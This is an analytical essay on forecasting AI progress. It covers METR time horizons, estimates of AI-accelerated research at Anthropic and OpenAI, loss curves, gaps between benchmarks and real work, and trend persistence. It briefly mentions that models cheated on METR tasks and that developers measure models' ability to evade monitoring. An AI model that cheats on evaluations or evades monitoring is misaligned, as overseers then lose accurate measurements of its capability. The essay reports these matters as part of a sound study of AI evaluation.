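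2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra squares a range of 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the same pace takes more and more labour to maintain. Cotra's rough estimate of the help needed by now is tenfold.

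Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, which is close. But self-reports of such gains are poor evidence. Kwa (2026), also of METR, recalls an experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, so the error may be smaller now.

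Kwa's own estimate starts from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a gain in research output of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer barely changes if code and other research work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. Computing power limits research too, and Kwa uses a formula in which labour has a weight of 0.55. The overall research speed-up is then

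2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

By the same formula, doubling the pace of research would take a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output. Cotra's requirement is higher mainly because progress also depends on growth in training compute, which does not speed up when researchers do. Under Cotra's first step, a research speed-up of 1.8 makes overall progress only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which published the eightfold figure, says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the experiment that Kwa recalls, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for that reduces the estimated gain in research output to about twofold. But AI probably also helps with work other than coding, and code output was still rising when the quarter ended. Kwa settles on a gain of roughly 2.5 times and notes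 that others at METR disagree with the model.

This evidence does not depend on benchmarks, and it suggests that by spring 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress, though by less than a factor of two. Kwa notes that in April Anthropic described the effect as well short of a doubling. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was making research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and aVALUE above two considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

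In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data.

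There was therefore probably some speed-up at Anthropic, and a doubling is a reasonable central estimate. It is plausible that AI caused most of it, but there is much less public evidence for this. Whether AI was the cause matters most for forecasts in which faster research produces better models, which speed up research again.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI tested 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The sevenfold speed-up that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found comes from fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The yearly fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%.

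The ratio is so large partly because the earlier trend was nearly flat. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, is the exception. Its loss was about as low as GPT-5.5's, a 2026 model. Part of the recent fall therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had already reached. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is 0.028, so this recovery accounts for roughly a quarter of the fall, and the rest is new progress.

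The most developed explanation for the break is that delayed research arrived all at once. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The dates also fit, since gw infers that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

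The figures are compatible with this explanation. Loss fell by about 0.04 over the two slow years and by about 0.12 over the next nine months. The average over the whole period is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the slow rate. If OpenAI's research was really advancing at that steadier pace, the stall and recovery would produce the break without any acceleration in research. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the hypothesis that any alternative must improve on. The hypothesis predicts that loss will soon fall more slowly, once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

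Scaling laws also suggest that the earlier trend was unusually slow. These are empirical rules that relate loss to computing power, typically in the form

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E is its lowest possible value, C is effective compute, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable part of the loss, L − E, shrinks by the same percentage every year. The yearly fall in loss should therefore get gradually smaller. Making loss fall seven times as fast takes seven times as many doublings of effective compute a year. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year before the break, it would now have to grow ten-million-fold, which is absurd. If it had been growing by only half each year, it would have to grow 17-fold, which is at least conceivable for a company catching up after a stall.

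Loss improved across several models in 2026, and OpenAI's figures show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model. A single larger training run could not explain this pattern, because it would produce only one jump, as it did with GPT-4.5. A series of larger runs could, but loss would then fall in steps, and only for as long as OpenAI kept enlarging its training runs faster than before.

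Measurement could also distort the trend. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it cannot have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier trend look too flat. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.861 per old token. The uncorrected figures would then omit a fall of 0.043, about two years of progress at the slow rate.

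The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Every model was tested on the same sample, so an unusually easy or hard selection would affect them all and mostly cancel out in comparisons. A more serious possibility is that OpenAI trained its recent models on more code like its own, which would make loss on OpenAI's code fall faster than loss on other text. Results on a second, unrelated body of text would show whether this happened.

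AI-assisted research might also have contributed. If it were the main cause, loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster after the backlog is gone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But the delay and larger training runs could explain most of the fall in loss so far without AI's help.

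### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The two companies test on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Techkoll reports METR's first impression that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat until 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That difference supports gw's account of a stall at OpenAI and makes the sevenfold ratio a poor guide to the industry. But Anthropic had no comparable stall, so if its loss did fall faster in 2026, a delay at OpenAI may not fully explain the speed-up.

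The companies published their curves as part of a dispute over how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected to relying on loss. According to oaoage's summary, he argued that loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and that developers can alter it by changing the training data or the test format. He also objected that a limit on loss would encourage developers to work harder on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research.

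Despite the disagreement over policy, both companies treat loss as a useful measure of pretraining. But loss misses a lot about a model's performance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI.

### Why the capability indices show no break in 2026

Neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, began to rise faster in February 2026. Both should have if base models had started to improve several times as fast at that date.

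Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll describes it, a model's results depend on how well its base model predicts text, which loss measures, and on how effectively the finished model uses a long output, for example to reason, check its work and try again. ECI and MCI let models write at length, so both raise a model's score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

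The step from GPT-4o to o3 came almost entirely from better use of output. Loss fell by only 0.002, while AECI rose by 22 points. In 2026, better base models may have contributed more to progress while the gains from long outputs slowed. Overall progress could then stay steady even though its sources had changed. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

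GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher on AECI. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.12 over nine months would add roughly 40 points, while ECI normally gains ten or 11 in that time. That ratio probably overstates the effect of lower loss, since GPT-4.5 may also have had better training after the pretraining stage. But even if the effect were only a quarter as large, lower loss would account for the whole of the usual gain, leaving none to be explained by reinforcement learning.

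Either progress in using long outputs has slowed sharply, as we would expect if reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, or the fall in loss on OpenAI's own code overstates its base models' general improvement. Testers could tell which by limiting every model to short answers. If METR's explanation is right, scores under that limit should show little of the 2024 speed-up and a clear break in 2026.

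## Whether benchmark growth shows up in real work

Time horizons and ECI both rely on tasks that a computer can score. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart often take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires the exponential to hold for ordinary work too, where instructions can be vague, much of the necessary background is known only to colleagues, and nobody has written a test for the right answer.

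AI is likely to improve first at tasks that can be scored. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

### Naam's comparison

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. The argument extends Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptical essay on AI that improves itself. In November 2026 Naam compared benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The table shows how many times longer the 80%-success horizon was on benchmarks or in forecasts than in each company's own work.

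| Benchmark or forecast | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon inferred from the ECI of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Horizon inferred from the frontier ECI on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The comparison gives AI several advantages. Both companies build the models, their staff know how to use them, and much of the work is programming, which models do well. If agents fall this far short of their benchmark results at these companies, they probably fall further short in an ordinary office.

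Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If so, forecasts based on that chart will become less accurate every year.

The *AI 2027* row is the least informative about benchmarks. The *AI 2027* team has already found that progress was slower than it predicted, so a large ratio there partly reflects a forecast that was too fast.

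Each ratio is a benchmark horizon divided by an internal one. The frontier horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours, so ratios of 133 and 177 imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, the companies' own models had benchmark horizons between six and seven hours.

Calculating the benchmark horizon requires converting ECI points to hours. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year and METR's current doubling time of 129 days, five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. A small error in points therefore produces a large error in hours.

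METR's direct measurements of recent models are not much more reliable. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 25 depending on how METR treated cheating, which is nearly as large as the gap Naam reports for OpenAI.

METR's hours and OpenAI's may not be equivalent either. METR times outside professionals and acknowledges that employees of AI companies would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, and they need one hour for a task that takes an outsider three, a 33-fold gap shrinks to 11-fold.

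### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) examines the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in their daily work. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

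In November the company followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
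| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says the agents failed the other 75%, but they may have completed some of those tasks with help. In the September data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

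Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

### What a doubled success rate means

The success rate doubled from 23% to 46%, but it can double only once more, to 92%, because it cannot exceed 100%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) have no upper limit, and they rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.9 in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. The seven-month gain would shrink from 25 percentage points to 16 even though the odds were growing as fast as before.

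Percentages from only two dates can't show whether that growth was steady, accelerating or a single jump when a better model arrived, because all three could produce the same two figures.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents might not explain the whole rise. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the work to half, overall success rises from 30% to 52% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's September post also says researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level work, which could hide some of the agents' improvement.

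METR's formula can convert the four percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below uses a single task length for each band, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are the bands' midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 150 days |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 570 days |

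The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, so OpenAI's data support a very short horizon at 80% success. The slow growth in that row fits Naam's claim that the gap is widening. At 50% success, however, the horizon's doubling time was almost as short as METR's 129 days.

The two rows differ because the odds of success grew more on the longer tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve reaches 80% at shorter tasks. Here, those tasks are about a tenth as long as the shortest in the two bands, so the result depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. If the curve's steepness had stayed the same, both horizons would have doubled about every 106 days, and the October horizon at 80% would be 28 minutes.

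The same four percentages are therefore consistent with doubling times from 106 to 570 days, and across that range the October horizon at 80% changes by less than a factor of two. The percentages support the claim that agents are less capable in real work than on benchmarks much better than the claim that they are improving more slowly. Success rates for tasks of five to 30 minutes would narrow the range of doubling times considerably.

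### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from critics: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The objection to ECI applies most strongly to the larger ratios. METR's measured horizon at 80% success passed three hours in April. From there, it would have reached six to seven hours by 1 September if it doubled every 129 days, or about nine hours if it doubled every 89. The 26.7 hours inferred from ECI is roughly three to four times as long. Using the measured trend instead would reduce OpenAI's ratio from 133 to between 32 and 46.

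Random error in ECI is too small to explain the remaining gap, though. A factor of 33 corresponds to about 25 ECI points, while the 90% interval for a model such as o3 is about three points wide. Forecasters already use the same conversion as Naam to extend METR's chart with ECI, so if the conversion is poor, their forecasts are unreliable too.

Anthropic may well be ahead. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's on ECI. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports Anthropic's own assessment that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself gave some of the ratings, and the measure is too different from OpenAI's to compare directly.

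But a lead for Anthropic could explain only the higher ratios for the frontier, not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores. Anthropic's agents might also do better at real work than other agents with similar benchmark scores, but outsiders can't check that. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls its redactions to METR's assessment irresponsible.

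Researchers sometimes ask for a fix that does not exist or an experiment that cannot work, and a person would fail at those tasks too. METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts, so at least the tasks it has timed are possible.

If a fifth of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October success rates to 57.5% and 44%. The rough horizon at 80% success would rise from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would be 77 minutes. The 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold in the first case and sevenfold in the second, which is still large.

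The effect could be greater if the estimate came directly from short tasks. If a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent could complete only 80%, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. A comparison at 50% success would be much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

None of the objections eliminates the gap, but several together could make it much smaller. A 5- to 40-fold gap seems more plausible than one above 100-fold.

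### A gap in level and a gap in slope

Suppose that agents' horizon in real work is always one thirty-third of their benchmark horizon. The two horizons then double at the same rate, so on a logarithmic chart they form parallel lines, with real work behind. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 129 days each, agents' horizon in real work is now what their benchmark horizon was about 21 months ago.

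The gap widens only if the doubling times differ. If B is the doubling time on benchmarks, W is the doubling time in real work, and the gap starts at G₀, then after t days

gap = G₀ · 2^(t/B − t/W)

If the doubling time is 129 days on benchmarks and 196 days in real work, a 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-work results would grow to about 126-fold in two years. If the doubling time were 129 days for both, the gap would stay at 33-fold.

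An agent with a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in real work needs 4.2 doublings to reach a 40-hour week. That would take about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 129 days, or 27 months if it doubles every 196 days. Someone who assumes the benchmark horizon applies to real work will expect agents to reach 40 hours too early at either rate. A forecast that corrects for the gap between the two horizons will fail only if they grow at different rates.

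Horizons often differ widely between types of task. METR, for example, found much shorter horizons for visual computer use. Even within OpenAI, the success rate was 79% on the monitoring tasks and 25% on the serving-code tasks. If the two sets of tasks were equally long, those rates would imply horizons almost 40 times apart on October's curve.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), rated its longer tasks for features that make real work messy. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. This is some evidence that the gap between benchmark performance and real work is constant, although even the messier tasks had to be suitable for automatic scoring, and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

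To show that models improve at different rates on benchmarks and real work, a company would need to give each new model the same random sample of its real tasks, including ones that researchers would normally keep for themselves. Keeping the sample fixed would prevent changes in what researchers delegate from looking like changes in the models' ability. The company would also need to time people on some of the tasks, remove the impossible ones, and test the same models on benchmarks.

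The test would also have to run long enough to distinguish a 129-day doubling time from a 196-day one. If each horizon has a random error of half a doubling, as METR's intervals roughly imply, that would take two measurements about two years apart. Larger samples and more frequent tests would shorten the wait, but the four months from June to October are unlikely to be enough.

### Productivity and spending

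A survey in OpenAI's November report measures usefulness without classifying tasks as successes or failures. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

The effect on research as a whole is smaller, because research also needs computing power. With the weight of 0.55 for labour that Kwa used, and the remaining 0.45 for computing power, the two answers imply that agents multiply research output by

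(1/0.6)^0.55 ≈ 1.32

(1/0.7)^0.45 ≈ 1.17

A gain of between 17% and 32% is useful but far from a doubling. The survey used hypothetical questions and covered only 101 people, and developers have misjudged their own gains from AI before.

Growth in the use of agents is a poor guide to these gains. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, partly because of a shift to more expensive models. Yet Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence that the pace at Anthropic has not doubled, reasoning that Anthropic's models are not far ahead of OpenAI's. The levelling off could also mean that researchers lacked the computing power to run more experiments, or that agents helped them run better ones.

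Revenue is an independent measure because it comes from customers rather than from the companies' own assessments. Todd's figures for the frontier companies' combined revenue imply doubling times of about 218 days in 2024, 163 in 2025 and 122 in early 2026. Real-world demand for AI has therefore also grown exponentially, at a pace similar to METR's time horizon. But part of the speed-up came from Anthropic's growing share, and customers' spending can rise faster than the benefit they get, as it may have for OpenAI's researchers.

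Revenue should lag behind capability because companies have to test a new model, find suitable tasks for it, arrange for someone to check the results and often change how their staff work. If that took a year, the faster progress that began in 2024 would appear in revenue in 2025, which is roughly what happened. The delay also means revenue could keep growing for some time after models stopped improving, as more companies started using existing ones.

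## When to expect a stall, a steady trend or a further speed-up

Many people who forecast AI progress put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to stop. Their argument has three premises:

1. The trend has lasted for about seven years.
2. Its inputs, mainly money, computing power, data and research effort, are still growing.
3. Earlier announcements that progress had stalled were wrong.

They conclude that nobody should predict a stall in the next year or two without strong evidence of a specific cause. Their premises, if true, are also a reason not to predict a speed-up, because a faster trend would break with the past just as much.

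### How long trends last

The age of a trend gives a rough idea of how much longer it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott suggested assuming that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life. A trend that is T years old will then last at least t more years with probability

T / (T + t)

For a trend seven years old, the chance of two more years is 7/9, or 78%.

| Trend | Age in years | Chance of one more year | Chance of two more years |
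|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth of the time horizon since 2019 | 7 | 88% | 78% |
| Faster growth of the time horizon since early 2024 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025 | 1.2 | 55% | 38% |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 | 0.8 | 44% | 29% |

Under this rule, an old trend is more likely to continue than a new one, so the long-run pace has better odds of lasting than any of the recent speed-ups. But the rule is a weak guide, because its answer depends on when the trend began and leaves out everything we know about the trend's causes. The rule also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment, but most people started asking about AI progress only once it was fast.

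Records of other technologies are better evidence. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. Each forecast started at a past date and used only the six years of data before it. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

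In their simplest model, costs change by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The squared error of a forecast then grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

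Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. This is a reason to give AI's trend since 2019 considerable weight, even though the trend since 2024 is more recent. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-moving technologies are less predictable. The typical random shock in a year was about three-quarters as large as the average yearly improvement.

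We can apply their full formula, which also allows for shocks that carry over into the next year, to the time horizon. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, the time horizon should double 3.7 times in two years, which is 13-fold growth. With seven years of data and the volatility typical of a technology that improves this fast, the formula gives a range of about threefold to 52-fold growth for the middle half of outcomes.

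| Growth over two years | Chance |
|---|---|
| None at all | 11% |
| Less than half the expected number of doublings, including none | 26% |
| Between half and one and a half times the expected number | 48% |
| More than one and a half times the expected number | 26% |

These chances are only a starting point, because they come from data on costs rather than capabilities. The time horizon has also grown faster than any cost in the data fell. The fastest fall was in DNA sequencing, at 57% a year. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies that had shown no significant improvement over their whole records. That probably removed some trends that had failed early, so the remaining ones look more persistent than trends in general.

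Why trends persist matters too. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time, while under Wright's law they fall as total production grows. Wright's law did only slightly better, because production had itself grown exponentially in almost every case.

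A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. So we can't tell from the historical data whether progress comes with time or only with growing effort. If it takes growing effort, the long history of AI's trend is a reason to expect it to continue only while its inputs keep growing.

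The rise in computer chips' clock frequency is a clear example of a trend that ended. From the mid-1980s, manufacturers made processors faster mainly by raising this frequency, the number of steps a processor performs per second. Dennard scaling made this possible. As transistors shrank, they needed less voltage and current, so each new generation could run about 40% faster without producing more heat per unit of area. Around 2005, leaking current ended this scaling, and clock frequencies have stayed at a few billion steps per second since.

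In 2004, Gott's rule would have given that 20-year-old trend a 91% chance of lasting two more years. An engineer who knew how much current was leaking had far better evidence than the trend's age. Current leakage is the kind of specific cause that meets the burden of proof.

Chips nevertheless kept improving, because manufacturers continued to fit more transistors on each one and used them to add processor cores. The trend Gordon Moore described also slowed without stopping. In 1965 he expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years.

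### Whether the inputs can keep growing

The best argument for expecting a slowdown is that steady gains in AI require exponentially growing resources. Until a benchmark saturates, scores tend to rise with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. On this view, progress has been steady because companies have kept multiplying their spending, and it will slow when they no longer can.

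If the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, roughly its long-run rate, while computing power per dollar doubles every two years, spending has to grow 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a budget of $100 billion would become $2.3 trillion after three years and $6.4 trillion after four.

So far, revenue has grown fast enough to attract that money. But if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year kept growing at the early 2026 rate of eightfold a year, it would reach about $51 trillion in three years, more than 40% of the world's current economic output. Revenue growth must therefore slow well before then, whatever happens to the technology.

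Electricity sets a similar limit. If chips also become twice as energy-efficient every two years, the power supply for the largest models has to grow 2.8-fold a year. Developers planned to finish the first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses for a single AI company in 2026. At this rate, they would need five gigawatts by about mid-2028. A rough 2025 estimate puts the cost of a five-gigawatt campus at $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing equipment.

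If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips would still increase computing power by about 40% a year, so it would double a quarter as often as before. If better software has supplied between half and two-thirds of progress and continues at the same rate, overall progress would fall to between 63% and 75% of its earlier pace. But software research needs computing power for experiments, so it could slow too, and overall progress could well fall to about half its earlier pace.

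Data could run short as well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Without the gains from data, efficiency would have improved about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale.

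Developers have only one internet's worth of text to train on, and they can filter it only so much. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, might fill the gap. Patel and Han did not test it, but they say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail. They also warn that careful filtering probably matters less for large models, and that many model improvements were valuable because they made much larger training runs possible. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster in 2026, so if there is a data wall, at least one leading company has not yet hit it.

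Reinforcement learning may be closer to its limit, since its share of total computing power can't keep rising. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a related concern that more reinforcement learning on the same base model might bring ever smaller gains. Better base models ease this problem, so the recent improvement in pretraining helps reinforcement learning as well as improving models directly.

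There is little sign that any of these limits will cause a stall in 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The second premise therefore holds for the near future, but it becomes much weaker from about 2028, when the next increases in computing power will require more money than any company has yet spent.

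### Earlier announcements of a stall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was hitting a wall. He noted that larger models still made basic errors of fact and reasoning, and doubted that increasing their size further would fix this. GPT-4 came out a year later with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and by April 2026 the longest time horizon was about 17 hours, roughly 300 times as long. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better than his prediction, since the tasks models can complete with 80% success are still much shorter than those they can complete with 50% success.

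In late 2024, news reports described disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* argues that progress had instead become harder for ordinary users to see. In about a year, models had gone from barely beating chance on PhD-level science questions to surpassing experts, but few people ask a chatbot such questions.

OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which suggests that the reports were largely right about pretraining. But it was a mistake to infer that AI as a whole would stall, because developers had found another source of progress in reasoning training. To predict a stall, a forecaster has to show both that one source of progress is failing and that nothing will replace it.

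The claims of August 2025 were based on less evidence. After OpenAI released GPT-5, some commentators took its modest improvements as proof that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people) was not close. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* objects that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had given no reason for this view except GPT-5 itself. One release is very little evidence about a trend. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had more than three times GPT-5's time horizon.

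Greenblatt drew a more careful conclusion from the same release. Before 2025, he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, and he noted that a one-time jump with o3 could explain even that. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his estimate for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

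If time horizons doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's 214 minutes, they would reach 7.5 hours in February 2026 and 9.6 hours in April. METR measured 12.0 and 17.4 hours. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too slow, but both predictions lie within METR's wide intervals. He also avoided the main error of those who claimed AI had hit a wall, because he treated a disappointing release as a reason to adjust a probability by a few points.

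Three failed announcements of a stall are weaker evidence against a future one than they seem. People can wrongly announce the end of a trend many times before it does end, so these failures do not show that the next announcement will be wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives a fourth announcement a one-in-five chance of being right. The record mainly shows that disappointment with a new model is a poor predictor of a stall. Todd's review of forecasts suggests the same, though it covers only one period of fast progress.

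### Whether acceleration compounds

Better AI models help researchers build the next models sooner, and those may help even more. The best current evidence for this argument concerns Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, and Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

Cotra calculates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra stresses that this means each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, which is more than nine extra colleagues would add, since a team of ten does not do ten times as much useful work. Cotra writes that if better models keep increasing this gain and the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

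If software supplied half of earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, and seven times as fast to quadruple it. On Cotra's assumptions, research labour would have to speed up by the square of those figures, which is 9-fold for doubling and 49-fold for quadrupling. Going from double to quadruple the pace would therefore require labour to speed up about fivefold again, even before allowing for diminishing returns.

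*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a general condition for acceleration to sustain itself. Let A stand for the efficiency of algorithms and C for AI capability. In simplified notation, the condition is

a + b·c > 1

- a is the percentage change in the yearly improvement of algorithms when A rises by 1%, apart from any help from AI
- b is the percentage change in that improvement when C rises by 1%
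- c is the percentage change in C when A rises by 1%

The sum has to exceed one because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by A, so it rises only if the improvement grows faster than A. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.4 and c is 1. The sum is then 0.7, so AI speeds up research, but the growth rate still falls unless computing power or human effort keeps increasing. If b is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.1 and the growth rate rises even if computing power and human effort stay constant.

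A company can therefore double its pace even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Better AI research assistants would raise the company's pace for a while, and growing inputs could keep it at that level. METR's estimate is evidence that b is above zero, but it does not show whether the sum is above or below one.

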